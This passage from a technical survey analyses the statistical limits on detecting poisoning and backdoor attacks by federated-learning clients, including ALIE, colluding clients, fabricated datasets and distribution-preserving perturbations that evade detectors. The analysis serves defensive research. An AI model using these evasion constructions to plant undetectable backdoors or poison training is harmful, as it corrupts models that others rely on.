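The average is under P because an adversary escapes detection only if its record looks like a typical honest record. Some papers state the lemma with the two distributions swapped. Aksoy and colleagues fix the false-positive rate under the null hypothesis but give the exponent as the divergence from the alternative to the null, which would be D(Q‖P) here. The monograph *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) gives D(P‖Q) for a test of P against Q.

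A case from the earlier sections shows that the exponent is D(P‖Q), not D(Q‖P). Honest updates are never large, and adversarial ones are large half the time. The server flags a client at its first large update, so it never flags an honest client (α = 0), and an adversary goes undetected for n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or exp(−n ln 2). This matches the lemma, since D(P‖Q) is ln 2. D(Q‖P) is infinite, and using it would wrongly imply that the probability of a missed detection falls faster than any exponential.

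The mistake also matters when both divergences are finite. In the first example of large and small updates, D(P‖Q) is 0.368 and D(Q‖P) is 0.511, so after 50 rounds the exponential terms differ by a factor of about 1,260. The mistake makes no difference in the Gaussian experiment of Aksoy and colleagues, because the two divergences are equal there. D(Q‖P) is the correct exponent for how fast α can fall when the server fixes β.

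The lemma describes a limit, and the error rates may approach it slowly. With a Gaussian shift of 0.2σ, 500 rounds give a total of 10 nats, and exp(−10) is 0.000045. At α = 0.01, the exact β is 0.016, about 350 times as large. Burnashev's bounds hold for any number of observations. From below,

ln β ≥ −[D(P‖Q) + h(α)]/(1 − α), where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)

and D(P‖Q) is now the total over all rounds. His upper bound includes a correction for how much the accumulated log ratio fluctuates under P. For independent rounds this correction grows only as √n, while the total divergence grows as n. After 5,000 rounds of the example, the total is 100 nats, and Burnashev's bounds place −ln β between 67 and 101. The exact value is 73.

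Burnashev's bounds do not require independence, so they also cover dependent rounds, whose divergences the chain rule combines. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the Chernoff-Stein lemma to continuous observations that may be correlated.

### The exponent for equal priors

A server that weighs both errors equally has a different exponent. Its smallest average error is half the overlap of the two densities, ½∫ min(p, q) dx. For any λ between 0 and 1, the smaller of two positive numbers a and b is at most a^λ b^(1−λ). Nielsen (2011), in *Chernoff information of exponential families*, uses this to derive Chernoff's bound. For n independent updates from the same pair of distributions, it becomes

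error ≤ ½ exp(−nC), where C = −min over λ of ln ∫ p^λ q^(1−λ) dx.

The exponent C is the *Chernoff information*. Chernoff also proved that no test can make the error fall at a faster exponential rate.

For a Gaussian shift, the integral equals exp(−λ(1 − λ)δ²/(2σ²)), which is smallest at λ = ½. This gives C = δ²/(8σ²), a quarter of the KL divergence. *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Nielsen, 2022) describes C as the smallest value that the larger of D(R‖P) and D(R‖Q) can take over all distributions R. In the Gaussian case, the mean of the best R is δ/2 from each of the two means. The divergence is proportional to the square of the shift, so half the shift gives a quarter of the divergence.

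The exponential form of the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives only a lower bound of ¼ exp(−n·D(P‖Q)) on the average error. For Gaussian shifts, the exponent in this bound is four times too large, because each of the two main steps in the proof doubles it. The Cauchy-Schwarz step replaces an overlap that falls as exp(−nD/4) with a bound that falls as exp(−nD/2), and the step using the concavity of the logarithm weakens this to exp(−nD).

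The Bretagnolle-Huber exponent is nevertheless exact in the example where honest updates are never large, because C equals D(P‖Q) there.

### A shift of 0.2σ over many rounds

When rounds are independent and Gaussian, the sum of the log ratios depends only on the sum of the observed values. With equal priors, the best test therefore averages the client's values and flags the client if the average exceeds δ/2. The average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the exact error is Φ(−δ√n/(2σ)). The table gives this error for a shift of 0.2σ, between the square-root form of the Bretagnolle-Huber bound and Chernoff's bound.

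| Rounds | Total KL (nats) | Bretagnolle-Huber minimum | Exact error | Chernoff maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.460 | 0.498 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.159 | 0.303 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.013 | 0.041 |

The server learns almost nothing from one round about whether a client's updates are honest or adversarial, but it can be almost certain after 500 rounds. A shift of 0.2σ over 100 rounds is exactly as easy to detect as a shift of 2σ in one round.

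Rare but conclusive evidence also builds up. In the earlier example of two uniform distributions, the average error falls from 0.495 after one round to 0.183 after 100 and 0.003 after 500.

The server needs more evidence to suspect a client when adversaries are uncommon. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) proposes a server that maintains a Bayesian belief about each client's trustworthiness. If the distributions of honest updates, p, and adversarial updates, q, are known, each round multiplies the odds that the client is adversarial by q(x)/p(x). If 1% of clients are adversarial, the evidence must reach ln 99, or 4.6 nats, before a client is as likely to be adversarial as honest. An adversary with a shift of 0.2σ adds 0.02 nats per round on average, so reaching that point takes about 230 rounds.

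Some detectors accumulate verdicts instead of log ratios. *DROP* (2025) clusters the updates in each round and adds to a client's penalty score when its update looks suspicious, which separates occasional false alarms from persistent suspicion. But reducing each round to a verdict loses information. In the Gaussian example, a majority vote over 100 verdicts has an error of about 0.21, compared with 0.159 for the average of the values. Aksoy and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error of a majority vote does not fall steadily as samples are added.

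Evidence from earlier rounds also helps a server that never flags any clients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, study adversaries that hide small perturbations in the noise of honest gradients and repeat them every round. They prove that a method can fail if shuffling the clients' identities within each round does not change its result. With enough clients, there is a training problem on which the method's expected loss stays above the optimum by an amount proportional to the adversarial fraction and to the variance of honest gradients. Median-based rules and Krum are such methods because they process each round separately.

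Their remedy is *worker momentum*, a running average of each client's gradients, which the server aggregates instead of the latest gradients. If the average keeps nine tenths of its old value and takes one tenth from the new gradient, its variance settles at 1/19 of a single gradient's variance. For a constant shift in independent noise, this is equivalent to a plain average over 19 rounds, and the error for a shift of 0.2σ falls from 0.460 to 0.331. Keeping 99% of the old value is equivalent to averaging over 199 rounds.

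### What stops the evidence from accumulating

These calculations assume that the server can attribute all n updates to the same client. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), for example, proposes a detector that uses a stable pseudonymous identifier to compare a client with its own history. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise assume that the set of adversarial clients stays fixed. If the set can change every round, their impossibility result applies to all algorithms, including those with memory. They suggest that registering participants in advance would stop adversaries from impersonating others or inventing extra clients.

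*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies clients that switch between honest and adversarial behaviour. A long memory is a disadvantage in this setting, because a client's old behaviour still affects how the server treats it after a switch. Over T rounds of training, worker momentum uses a window of order √T, while the paper's own method uses one of order log T on average. For T = 10,000, these are around 100 and 10 rounds, ignoring constants. The paper's method nearly matches the convergence rate for clients that never switch, provided the number of switches is at most of order √T.

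Switching also weakens the evidence. Suppose a client shifts its updates by 0.2σ in a random tenth of the rounds and behaves honestly in the rest. If the server does not know which rounds to examine, the divergence per round is about 0.0002 nats, compared with 0.02 for a client that attacks in every round. Detection therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

Clients may take part so rarely that the server has no history for them. In *cross-device* federated learning, where the clients are phones or similar devices, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says that each client will probably take part in a task only once and that the server cannot use client identifiers. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) makes similar assumptions, partly for privacy. *Motley* (2022), a benchmark, gives 0.1% to 1% as the typical share of clients sampled per round. At 1%,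 a client that is always available takes part in about 5 of 500 rounds, and the error at 0.2σ is 0.41, compared with 0.013 for a client that takes part in all 500. In *cross-silo* learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, and most take part in most rounds, so the calculation for 500 rounds is far more relevant.

Even with stable identities and full participation, updates from the same client are not independent draws from P, because a user's data change little between rounds. A client with unusual data therefore sends unusual updates every round. Suppose that 10% of the variance σ² comes from lasting differences between users and 90% from fresh noise in each round. Averaging over rounds removes the fresh noise, but the variance of the average never falls below 0.1σ². After 500 rounds, the error at a shift of 0.2σ is 0.377, and unlimited rounds would reduce it only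 to 0.376. By then the server can estimate precisely how far the client deviates from the others, but it cannot determine whether an attack or the client's data caused the deviation.

The honest distribution also drifts as the model learns. A server that fits P during an initial trusted phase, as GShield does, may later compare clients with an outdated standard. If the honest mean has since moved by 0.2σ in the adversary's direction, honest clients exactly match the server's model of an adversary. With independent rounds and the threshold at 0.1σ, the server would flag 98.7% of honest clients after 500 rounds, and more data would increase that share. Comparing clients within the same round removes drift that they all share, but not drift that depends on each client's data.

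### Many coordinates in one update

Coordinates within an update can also supply evidence that no single value provides. Let honest updates have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let adversarial ones have the same covariance and mean μ, with both distributions Gaussian. Then

ln(p(x)/q(x)) = ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x = ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ − μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

Under P the last term averages zero, so

D(P‖Q) = ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

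The best test uses only the single number μᵀΣ⁻¹x, and its average error is Φ(−√(D/2)).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which honest updates vary less. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a two-coordinate example with variances of 100 and 1. A one-unit shift produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats along the first coordinate and 0.5 nats along the second. A threshold on update length cannot distinguish these shifts because they are equally long.

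If the coordinates are independent, their divergences add. A shift of 0.08 standard deviations in one coordinate contributes 0.0032 nats, and the best test of that coordinate alone has an error of 0.484, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A million such coordinates give 3,200 nats and a combined shift of 80 standard deviations, so the best test of all of them together has an error smaller than 10⁻³⁴⁰.

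Correlation can remove nearly all of this evidence. If the coordinates are perfectly correlated, they all repeat the same value, so a million of them are as informative as one and the divergence is 0.0032 nats. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of d coordinates, a shift of a standard deviations in each gives

D(P‖Q) = ½da²/(1 + (d − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the divergence over the million coordinates is 0.32 nats instead of 3,200, and the error rises to 0.345. This weak correlation matters because honest updates then tend to move all the coordinates up or down together, as the adversary does. If the adversary instead raised half of the coordinates and lowered the other half, this shared movement would not hide the change, and the divergence would be about 3,230 nats.

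### Can "A Little Is Enough" hide in honest variance?

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) present an attack, usually known as ALIE, that slightly changes every coordinate. They claim that the attacker can avoid detection by keeping the changes within a computable range, even when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. The corrupted clients first train normally and use their results to estimate each parameter's mean and standard deviation. They then all send the same vector, which lies z standard deviations from the estimated mean in every coordinate.

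The attacker chooses z based on how many honest clients are likely to lie further out. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are corrupted, so the attacker needs two honest clients beyond its own value to control the median, and the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. The experiments used z = 1.5 on a digit-recognition network and z = 1 on an image classifier with about a million parameters.

The defences that Baruch and colleagues examined process each round separately. One of them, the trimmed mean, also processes each coordinate separately, and a value one standard deviation from the mean is not unusual in a single coordinate. Krum compares distances between whole vectors, but these don't reveal the attack either. With each coordinate measured in standard deviations, an honest vector with d coordinates has an average squared distance of d from the mean. The attack vector has the same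 squared distance at z = 1, and at smaller z it is closer to the mean than honest vectors usually are.

A test on all coordinates jointly could do much better. If an attacker added one standard deviation to each of a million independent coordinates of an otherwise honest update, the divergence would be 500,000 nats. ALIE is even easier to recognise in this case because it also leaves out the honest noise. An honest update would have about 500,000 coordinates above the mean, within a few thousand, while ALIE's would have nearly all of them above it. The claim that the attack hides within honest variance therefore holds only for individual coordinates.

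This argument assumes that the coordinates are independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the same added shift gives only 1 nat of divergence, and the best test has an error of 0.24. The server would also have to know the covariance matrix, which has about 500 billion distinct entries for a million parameters. The 51 clients in the experiments supply only 51 vectors per round for estimating it. ALIE may therefore escape practical detectors, but the paper does not prove that it escapes every test. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), a reviewer similarly objected that the attack goes unnoticed only by the particular defences in the paper.

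### Colluding clients

Evidence adds up across independent clients as it does across independent rounds. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 clients are adversaries, each with a shift of σ. If the server knew which 30 to suspect, their divergences would add up to 15 nats, and the error in detecting the attack would fall from 0.067 to 0.003.

Colluders can also make each update look honest on its own. Suppose m adversarial clients all send the same vector, drawn from P. Each client's update then has exactly the distribution P, so a test that examines one client at a time cannot do better than guessing. If a coordinate has variance σ² under P, its average over m honest clients with independent updates has variance σ²/m, while its average over the colluders still has variance σ² because their values are identical.

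The KL divergence separates these two kinds of evidence. Write Q for the joint distribution of the colluders' updates and Q_k for the distribution of client k's update alone. Then

D(Q ‖ P × … × P) = Σ_k D(Q_k‖P) + D(Q ‖ Q_1 × … × Q_m).

The sum measures how far each client departs from P, and the last term measures how far the clients depend on one another. When all the colluders send the same draw from P, the sum is zero and the last term is infinite for continuous updates. Two independent honest clients would almost never send identical vectors, so a server that checks for copies makes neither kind of error. This check would catch ALIE, since all its corrupted clients send the same vector. Burnashev notes that, for Gaussian distributions in general, a test with α = β = 0 exists if the covariance matrix is singular under one hypothesis and the identity under the other.

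Colluders can avoid exact copies by sending vectors that are only correlated. Burnashev gives the divergence for this case as

D(P × … × P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ_i (ln λ_i + 1/λ_i − 1),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the colluders' correlation matrix. For 10 colluders with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, one eigenvalue is 1.9 and the other nine are 0.9, which gives 0.11 nats per coordinate. One coordinate tells the server little, but 100 independent coordinates give 11 nats.

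The server need not know in advance which clients collude, because it can compare every pair of updates. If an update has a million independent coordinates, the measured correlation between two honest clients' updates has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.001. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore about 100 standard deviations from zero, which is easy to detect even among the 4,950 pairs that 100 clients form.

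The test becomes less reliable when honest clients resemble one another, as two users who type in the same language may. The honest joint distribution is then no longer a product of identical copies of P, and the test requires knowing how much similarity to expect. Colluders can remain undetectable by matching that joint distribution exactly, but the updates they send as a group are then ones that honest clients would also send.

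## Proofs for a server that does not know the distributions

The bounds so far assume that the server knows P and Q. A real server has to estimate P from updates it cannot verify, and it may never learn Q, so its error can be far higher than those bounds. Pichler and colleagues proved how much higher in a related problem, detecting backdoors in a trained model.

### Four detectors with increasing knowledge

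In Pichler and colleagues' setting, someone trains a model on N examples drawn independently from a clean distribution P₀. An attacker may first have replaced a fraction γ of the examples with draws from a backdoor distribution P_b, so that each example comes from the mixture P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀. The detector has to decide whether this happened. They define four types of detector, each with a counterpart in federated learning.

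| Type | What the detector has | Federated counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and M clean examples | A server with one client's update and some trusted data |
| 1 | The training data and M clean examples | A server that can inspect the client's data |
| 2 | The training data and P₀ | A server that also knows exactly what honest data look like |
| 3 | The training data, P₀ and P_b | A server that knows the attack as well |

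Each type can do at least as well as the one above it in the table. For example, a Type 1 detector can train the model itself, and a Type 2 detector can draw its own clean examples from P₀. A proof that Type 2 detectors fail therefore also covers Types 0 and 1.

Type 3 is the case that the earlier sections analysed. Lemma 1 of the paper applies the minimum error from those sections to N examples and adds a simpler lower bound:

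½ − ½TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ) ≥ ½ − (γN/2)·TV(P₀, P_b),

where P₀ᴺ is the distribution of N independent draws from P₀. The right-hand value is lower because N draws can increase the total variation at most N-fold. If the attacker replaces 1% of 1,000 examples and the total variation between P₀ and P_b is 0.01, every detector has an error of at least 0.45.

An attacker can choose P_b as close to P₀ as it likes, so no detector can guarantee anything against every P_b that differs from P₀. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only backdoor distributions whose total variation distance from P₀ is at least 1 − b, for some small b. This restriction heavily favours the detector. With b = 0.001 and every example replaced, a Type 3 detector needs only one example to reach an error of 0.0005.

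### No detector works against every adversary

Theorem 1 concerns a Type 2 detector that has to work for every pair (P₀, P_b) at that distance. If an example can take infinitely many values, the detector's worst-case error is ½, the same as guessing. If an example can take K values, an error of at most r requires

N ≥ ½ ln(2r) + √(¼(ln 2r)² + (bK − 1) ln(1/(2r))),

which is roughly √(bK ln(1/(2r))) when K is large.

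The proof is a version of the birthday problem. Let clean examples be uniform over the K values. The attacker secretly picks m = bK values at random and draws all its examples from those. A detector given the m values would recognise the attack almost immediately, but to any other detector each example looks like a uniform draw from all K values. The attacker's smaller pool makes repeated values more likely, and only these repeats can reveal the attack. They are rare until N approaches √m, so the error is at least ½ exp(−N²/(m − N)).

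Suppose K is 10¹² and b is 0.001, so m is 10⁹. After 1,000 examples, the error is still at least 0.4995. If an attacker replaces all of 100,000 examples, they contain about five repeats on average, compared with 0.005 for the clean distribution. With this many examples, a detector that looks for repeats is wrong less than 1% of the time.

For a detector that knows the m values, D(P_b‖P₀) is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats per example. If the detector does not know them, the distribution of a single example is an average over all the attacker's possible choices. That average is P₀, so the divergence is zero. The same random strategy defeats every detector that does not know the m values.

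Pichler and colleagues evaluated the bound for several well-known datasets, with r = 0.1 and b = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2 × 10⁶ | 10 |

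CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. Of these five datasets, only Iris, with 150 flowers, is large enough to satisfy its bound, but satisfying the bound does not prove that detection works. Theorem 2 of the paper gives a sufficient condition, based on a detector that compares the observed frequency of each value with P₀. For Iris, this condition requires about 4 × 10¹³ examples even if the attacker replaces all of them, so the gap between the two theorems is very wide. The condition is realistic only when there are very few possible values. With ten values and a tenth of the examples replaced, about 27,000 examples are enough.

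### From training data to client updates

A client can poison its data and then train as the protocol requires. It computes its update from the poisoned data, so by the data-processing inequality, a server that could not tell clean data from poisoned data cannot tell the resulting updates apart either. Theorem 1 therefore extends to federated clients of this kind.

The argument also works directly on updates. Suppose a client privately computes a million honest updates from fresh data and then, in each round, sends one of them at random. Its distribution sits on a million vectors, so its total variation from a continuous P is 1. Yet each update on its own is a draw from P, and the server has no evidence until the client repeats one. (This ignores changes in the model between rounds.)

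This client does no damage, because everything it sends is an honest update. The adversary in the proof of Theorem 1 is equally harmless, because it differs from the clean distribution only in which typical values it uses. The theorem rules out a detector that finds every large difference between distributions. A server only needs to detect the differences that harm the model, and the theorem does not cover that smaller task.

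Pichler and colleagues give one example of a harmful attack, in which the attacker knows the test. Two classes of points lie on either side of a line. The detector projects each labelled point onto a fixed direction and checks whether the projections have the right distribution. The attacker flips labels and moves the points so that the distribution of the projections stays exactly the same. With half of 150 points altered, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and so did not detect the attack, although the classifier's decision boundary moved. A detector that used another direction might have caught the change. The example shows that a harmful attack can evade a fixed test the attacker knows, but not that it can evade all tests.

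The theorem also does not limit a server that has information about Q. The number of clean examples, M, does not appear in the bound, so more honest data cannot help a detector that must cover every adversary. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attack or the data. They also observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models and give no false-alarm rates for clean ones, so α is unknown.

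### Honest clients with different data

The server may also be uncertain about P. The earlier sections treated P as one distribution that includes the differences between users. This is enough if the server knows how common each kind of user is and only the average false-alarm rate matters. To protect every honest client, including those with unusual data, the server has to test a *composite hypothesis*: that the update came from some distribution in a set 𝒫 of allowed honest distributions.

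Let α now be the largest false-alarm probability over the set. For every P in 𝒫,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q),

so the strongest bound comes from the allowed distribution closest to Q. In the same way, the KL bounds hold with the smallest divergence between Q and any member of 𝒫.

Suppose that honest values of one coordinate have standard deviation σ and a mean between −σ and σ that depends on the user, while adversarial values have mean 2σ and the same standard deviation. The adversary's divergence from a user with mean zero is 2 nats, which would allow an average error of 0.159. Its divergence from the closest honest user, whose mean is σ, is 0.5 nats, and the smallest error that the server can guarantee is 0.309. An adversary that uses a mean of σ is indistinguishable from an honest user with that mean.

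The closest honest distribution may also be a mixture. Suppose one group of honest users always sends a positive value and another always sends a negative one, while the adversary sends either with equal probability. The divergence D(P‖Q) is ln 2 for each group, yet an equal mixture of the groups matches Q exactly. A server that flags every positive value catches half the adversary's updates but also flags every update from the first group. No test of a single update can bring α + β below 1. Over several rounds the adversary becomes easy to detect, because an honest user never changes sign and the adversary keeps the same sign for n rounds with probability only 2¹⁻ⁿ.

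Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, work out the best evidence against a composite hypothesis. They use *e-variables*, which are non-negative scores whose average is at most 1 under every distribution in 𝒫. By Markov's inequality, a server that flags clients with a score of 1/α or more has a false-alarm probability of at most α for every allowed honest client. Larsson and colleagues prove that there is always an e-variable whose average logarithm under Q is at least as large as that of any other. It is a generalised likelihood ratio, q(x)/p*(x), where p* is the density of the *reverse information projection* of Q onto 𝒫. For a convex set, meaning one that includes all mixtures of its members, and a finite minimum divergence, *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) characterises this projection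 P* by

D(Q‖P*) = smallest value of D(Q‖P) over P in 𝒫.

In the Gaussian example, P* is the distribution with mean σ, and the best score for a value x is exp(x/σ − 1.5). The logarithm of an adversarial client's score averages 0.5 nats per round. If rounds are independent, the server can multiply the scores. With α = 0.01, the product has to reach 100, so its logarithm has to reach 4.6 nats, which takes about nine rounds. If the server knew that the client's honest mean was zero, the logarithm would grow by an average of 2 nats per round, and the server would need two or three rounds.

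The adversary's distribution is usually uncertain too. *Minimax robust detection* covers the case where the honest and adversarial distributions are each known only to belong to some set, and *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) reviews the theory. For certain kinds of set, there is a *least favourable pair*, one honest and one adversarial distribution that are harder to tell apart than any other such pair. The best test for that pair does at least as well on every other pair. If the two sets overlap, the least favourable pair is the same distribution twice, and the server can guarantee nothing better than guessing.

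### Poisoned data and correct training

A client can place itself inside the honest set by changing only its data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, describe a client that fabricates a dataset and then performs every later step correctly. Even if the server demanded the data and a proof of the computation, the client could provide both and claim the data are genuine. In content moderation, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive, the server has no ground truth to refute that claim. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that discarding such a client as an outlier may also discard a minority's views.

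Each dataset has its own distribution of updates, and 𝒫 contains the distributions for every dataset an honest user might hold. If the fabricated dataset is one of these, Q belongs to 𝒫, so the smallest divergence is zero and α + β is at least 1. More rounds do not help, because an honest user with the same data would send the same sequence of updates.

Any data poisoning attack can also be carried out as a gradient attack, in which the client sends arbitrary gradients. As *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes, the client can compute the gradients of the poisoned data and send those. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the converse for personalised federated learning, where each user keeps an individual model tied to a shared one. If some converging gradient attack can steer the shared model to a target, an attacker restricted to poisoning data can also bring it as close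 to that target as they want with some dataset.

Their theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a learning method that recovers each honest user's preferred model when the user supplies enough data. They show that linear and logistic regression can satisfy these conditions, but the losses of deep networks are not convex. The equivalence also concerns only where the shared model ends up, so a dataset that reproduces a strong gradient attack may be unlike anything an honest user would hold. In that case, Q lies outside 𝒫 and the server may be able to detect the attack.

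The training method can also limit which updates an honest client could send. In the personalised system, each client reports the gradient of a penalty on the distance between its own model and the shared one. If the penalty is λ times the distance, no honest gradient is longer than λ, so the server can reject longer vectors without rejecting any honest update, though an adversary can still send any vector up to that length. With a squared-distance penalty, there is no such limit, because any vector is a possible gradient.

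### Changing an honest update without changing its distribution

An adversarial client can also compute its honest update first and then decide how to alter it. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, studies an adversary of this kind that sees n independent standard normal values and may add a or −a to each, or leave it unchanged. Smirnov constructs random moves, with probabilities that depend on the value, after which the values still follow the standard normal distribution exactly. On average, the moves leave a fraction G(a) of the values unchanged. For a of about 2 or less, G(a) is very close to (4/π) exp(−π²/(2a²)).

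If the adversary has to change noticeably more than a fraction 1 − G(a) of the values, a test with small errors exists for large n. If it may leave slightly more than a fraction G(a) unchanged, every test has α + β close to 1. At a = 1, G(a) is about 0.009, so the adversary can move about 99% of the values by one standard deviation and remain undetectable.

At a = 0.5, G(a) is so small that α + β would still be at least 0.996 even if an adversary changed every one of a million values by half a standard deviation. If the adversary had chosen the signs of these changes before seeing the data, the sum of squares would have risen by about 250,000, or 177 times its own standard deviation, and the changes would have been trivial to detect.

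Knowing the adversary's strategy does not help the server here, because Q is practically equal to P. However, the adversary cannot move the average of a coordinate in a direction of its choice, as it can in the attack of Baruch and colleagues, because the altered values must keep the honest mean. The construction also requires independent Gaussian coordinates with a known spread, which real updates may not have.

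### Spectral Sentinel's threshold at σ²f² = 0.25

In *Spectral Sentinel*, Mishra (2025) claims that there is a sharp limit on what a server without trusted data can detect. Let σ² be the variance of each coordinate of the honest updates, and let f measure how many clients are adversarial. According to Theorem 3, detection is possible when σ²f² is below 0.25, but at or above that value no algorithm can reliably separate attacks from honest variation. The one-paragraph proof relies mainly on the claim that, above the threshold, adversarial updates can exactly match the first and second moments of honest ones, which supposedly makes detection impossible.

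Two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ. Suppose an honest coordinate follows the standard normal distribution and the adversary sends 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but a normal value is exactly 1 or −1 with probability zero. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, and a server that checks for these two values makes no errors.

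The example also works with limited precision. A server that flags every coordinate whose absolute value lies between 0.9 and 1.1 catches all the adversarial values and 9.7% of the honest ones. If it requires ten independent coordinates to fall in that range, the false-alarm probability is below 10⁻¹⁰. The step in the proof would be valid if both distributions were Gaussian, since means and covariances determine a Gaussian, but the theorem does not assume that they are.

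The claim below the threshold fails as well, because a client that sends draws from P is undetectable whatever the value of σ²f².

The units are also a problem, because multiplying every update by 10 leaves the KL divergence unchanged but raises σ² by a factor of 100. In the paper's results, σ²f² is 0.0026 when 10% of clients are adversarial, so this change of units would raise it to 0.26 and make an easy case impossible. The paper also defines f inconsistently, as a fraction below ½ in the abstract and as a number of clients below n/2 in the threat model.

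The detector compares the eigenvalues of the updates' covariance matrix with the *Marchenko-Pastur law*, which describes those eigenvalues when the entries of the updates are independent random numbers with equal variance. Mishra reports detection rates between 96.3% and 98.1%, with 2.0% false alarms, as the adversarial share rises from 10% to 49%. In these trials σ²f² never exceeds 0.0556, less than a quarter of the supposed threshold, so they do not test it. Mishra also reports only one rate for each adversarial share, without separating the twelve kinds of attack in the experiments. Elsewhere the paper reports a lower rate, 73.2%, for coordinated attacks that change only a few directions in chosen parts of the network.

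A separate plot shows the detection rate falling from 97% to 45% at 0.25. This could be a real limit of the paper's detector, but it does not prove that every other detector would fail. The paper's table marks detection without noise as impossible above the threshold, yet the same detector reaches 82.5% there when privacy noise is added to the updates. Mishra attributes this to the noise disrupting coordination between adversaries. But if the noise is independent of the updates and is added after the adversaries have chosen theirs, the server could have added it itself, so by the data-processing inequality, detection must have been possible without it.

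Correlated coordinates are also a problem. In the earlier example with a million coordinates and a correlation of 0.01 between every pair, the honest covariance matrix has one eigenvalue about 10,000 times as large as the others. The Marchenko-Pastur law does not allow for such an eigenvalue, so the detector could treat it as a sign of attack even if every client were honest.

### Detecting a restricted class of adversaries

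Theorem 1 of Pichler and colleagues fixes the number of observations and lets the number of possible values grow. If the number of values is fixed and the number of observations grows instead, a server can identify the adversary without knowing the honest or adversarial distribution. Li, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli prove this in *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (2013) for a group of at least three sequences, one of which is an outlier. Each sequence corresponds to one client's n independent observations from a finite set of values. All honest clients share one distribution P, and the single adversary follows another distribution Q.

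Their test considers each client in turn as the suspect. It pools the observed frequencies of the remaining clients, measures the KL divergence of each remaining client from the pool, and adds these up. The suspect whose removal makes the others most alike is the one that the test selects. With both distributions known, the best achievable error falls roughly as exp(−2nB), where

B = −ln Σ √(p(x)q(x)).

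The factor of 2 arises because the server mistakes an honest client for the adversary only when the adversary resembles an honest client and that honest client also resembles the adversary. A server that knows only P can achieve the same exponent. A server that knows neither distribution can still make the error fall exponentially, with an exponent that approaches 2B as the number of clients grows.

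In the earlier example, where an update is large with probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.5 under the other, 2B is 0.223. After 50 rounds the exponential term is about 0.00001. *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing via Mean- and Median-Based Tests* (2026) notes that a large group helps because it allows an accurate estimate of the honest distribution.

These guarantees depend on how many adversaries there may be. If there may be no adversary, Li and colleagues prove that no universal test can make every error probability fall exponentially, even when the server knows P. A modified test still identifies an adversary, if there is one, with exponentially falling error, and its false-alarm probability goes to zero more slowly. If there may be any number of adversaries, each with a different distribution, no universal test has exponentially falling errors, even when the server knows P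 and knows that there is an attack. The guarantees also assume that all honest clients share the distribution P. If their distributions differ, the test would tend to select the honest client with the most unusual data.

### What trusted data can add

Trusted data let the server estimate P independently. Suppose honest values of one coordinate have an unknown mean and a known standard deviation σ, and an adversary always adds 2σ. A server that knew the mean would have an error of 0.159. A server that estimates the mean from M trusted updates has an error of Φ(−1/√(1 + 1/M)), which is 0.240 for one trusted update and 0.163 for 25. A modest number of trusted updates is nearly as good as knowing the mean here, because the server already knows that the adversary adds 2σ.

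Pichler and colleagues give a general version of this result. Detection is *learnable* for a set of allowed pairs (P₀, P_b) if some procedure, given enough clean examples, comes within any chosen margin of the best possible error for all the pairs at once. A Type 1 detector can come as close as desired to the error of a Type 3 detector if and only if detection is learnable, so the theorem does not establish that any particular attack is learnable.

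Trusted data can also justify a smaller honest set. In the example where honest means range from −σ to σ and the adversary's mean is 2σ, the guaranteed error is 0.309. If reference data show that honest means stay within 0.5σ of zero, the closest honest client is 1.5σ from the adversary and the error falls to 0.227. But if the reference data come from an unrepresentative group, honest clients outside it can be flagged more often. A client whose true mean is σ is flagged 40% of the time when the threshold moves to 1.25σ, compared with 31% before.

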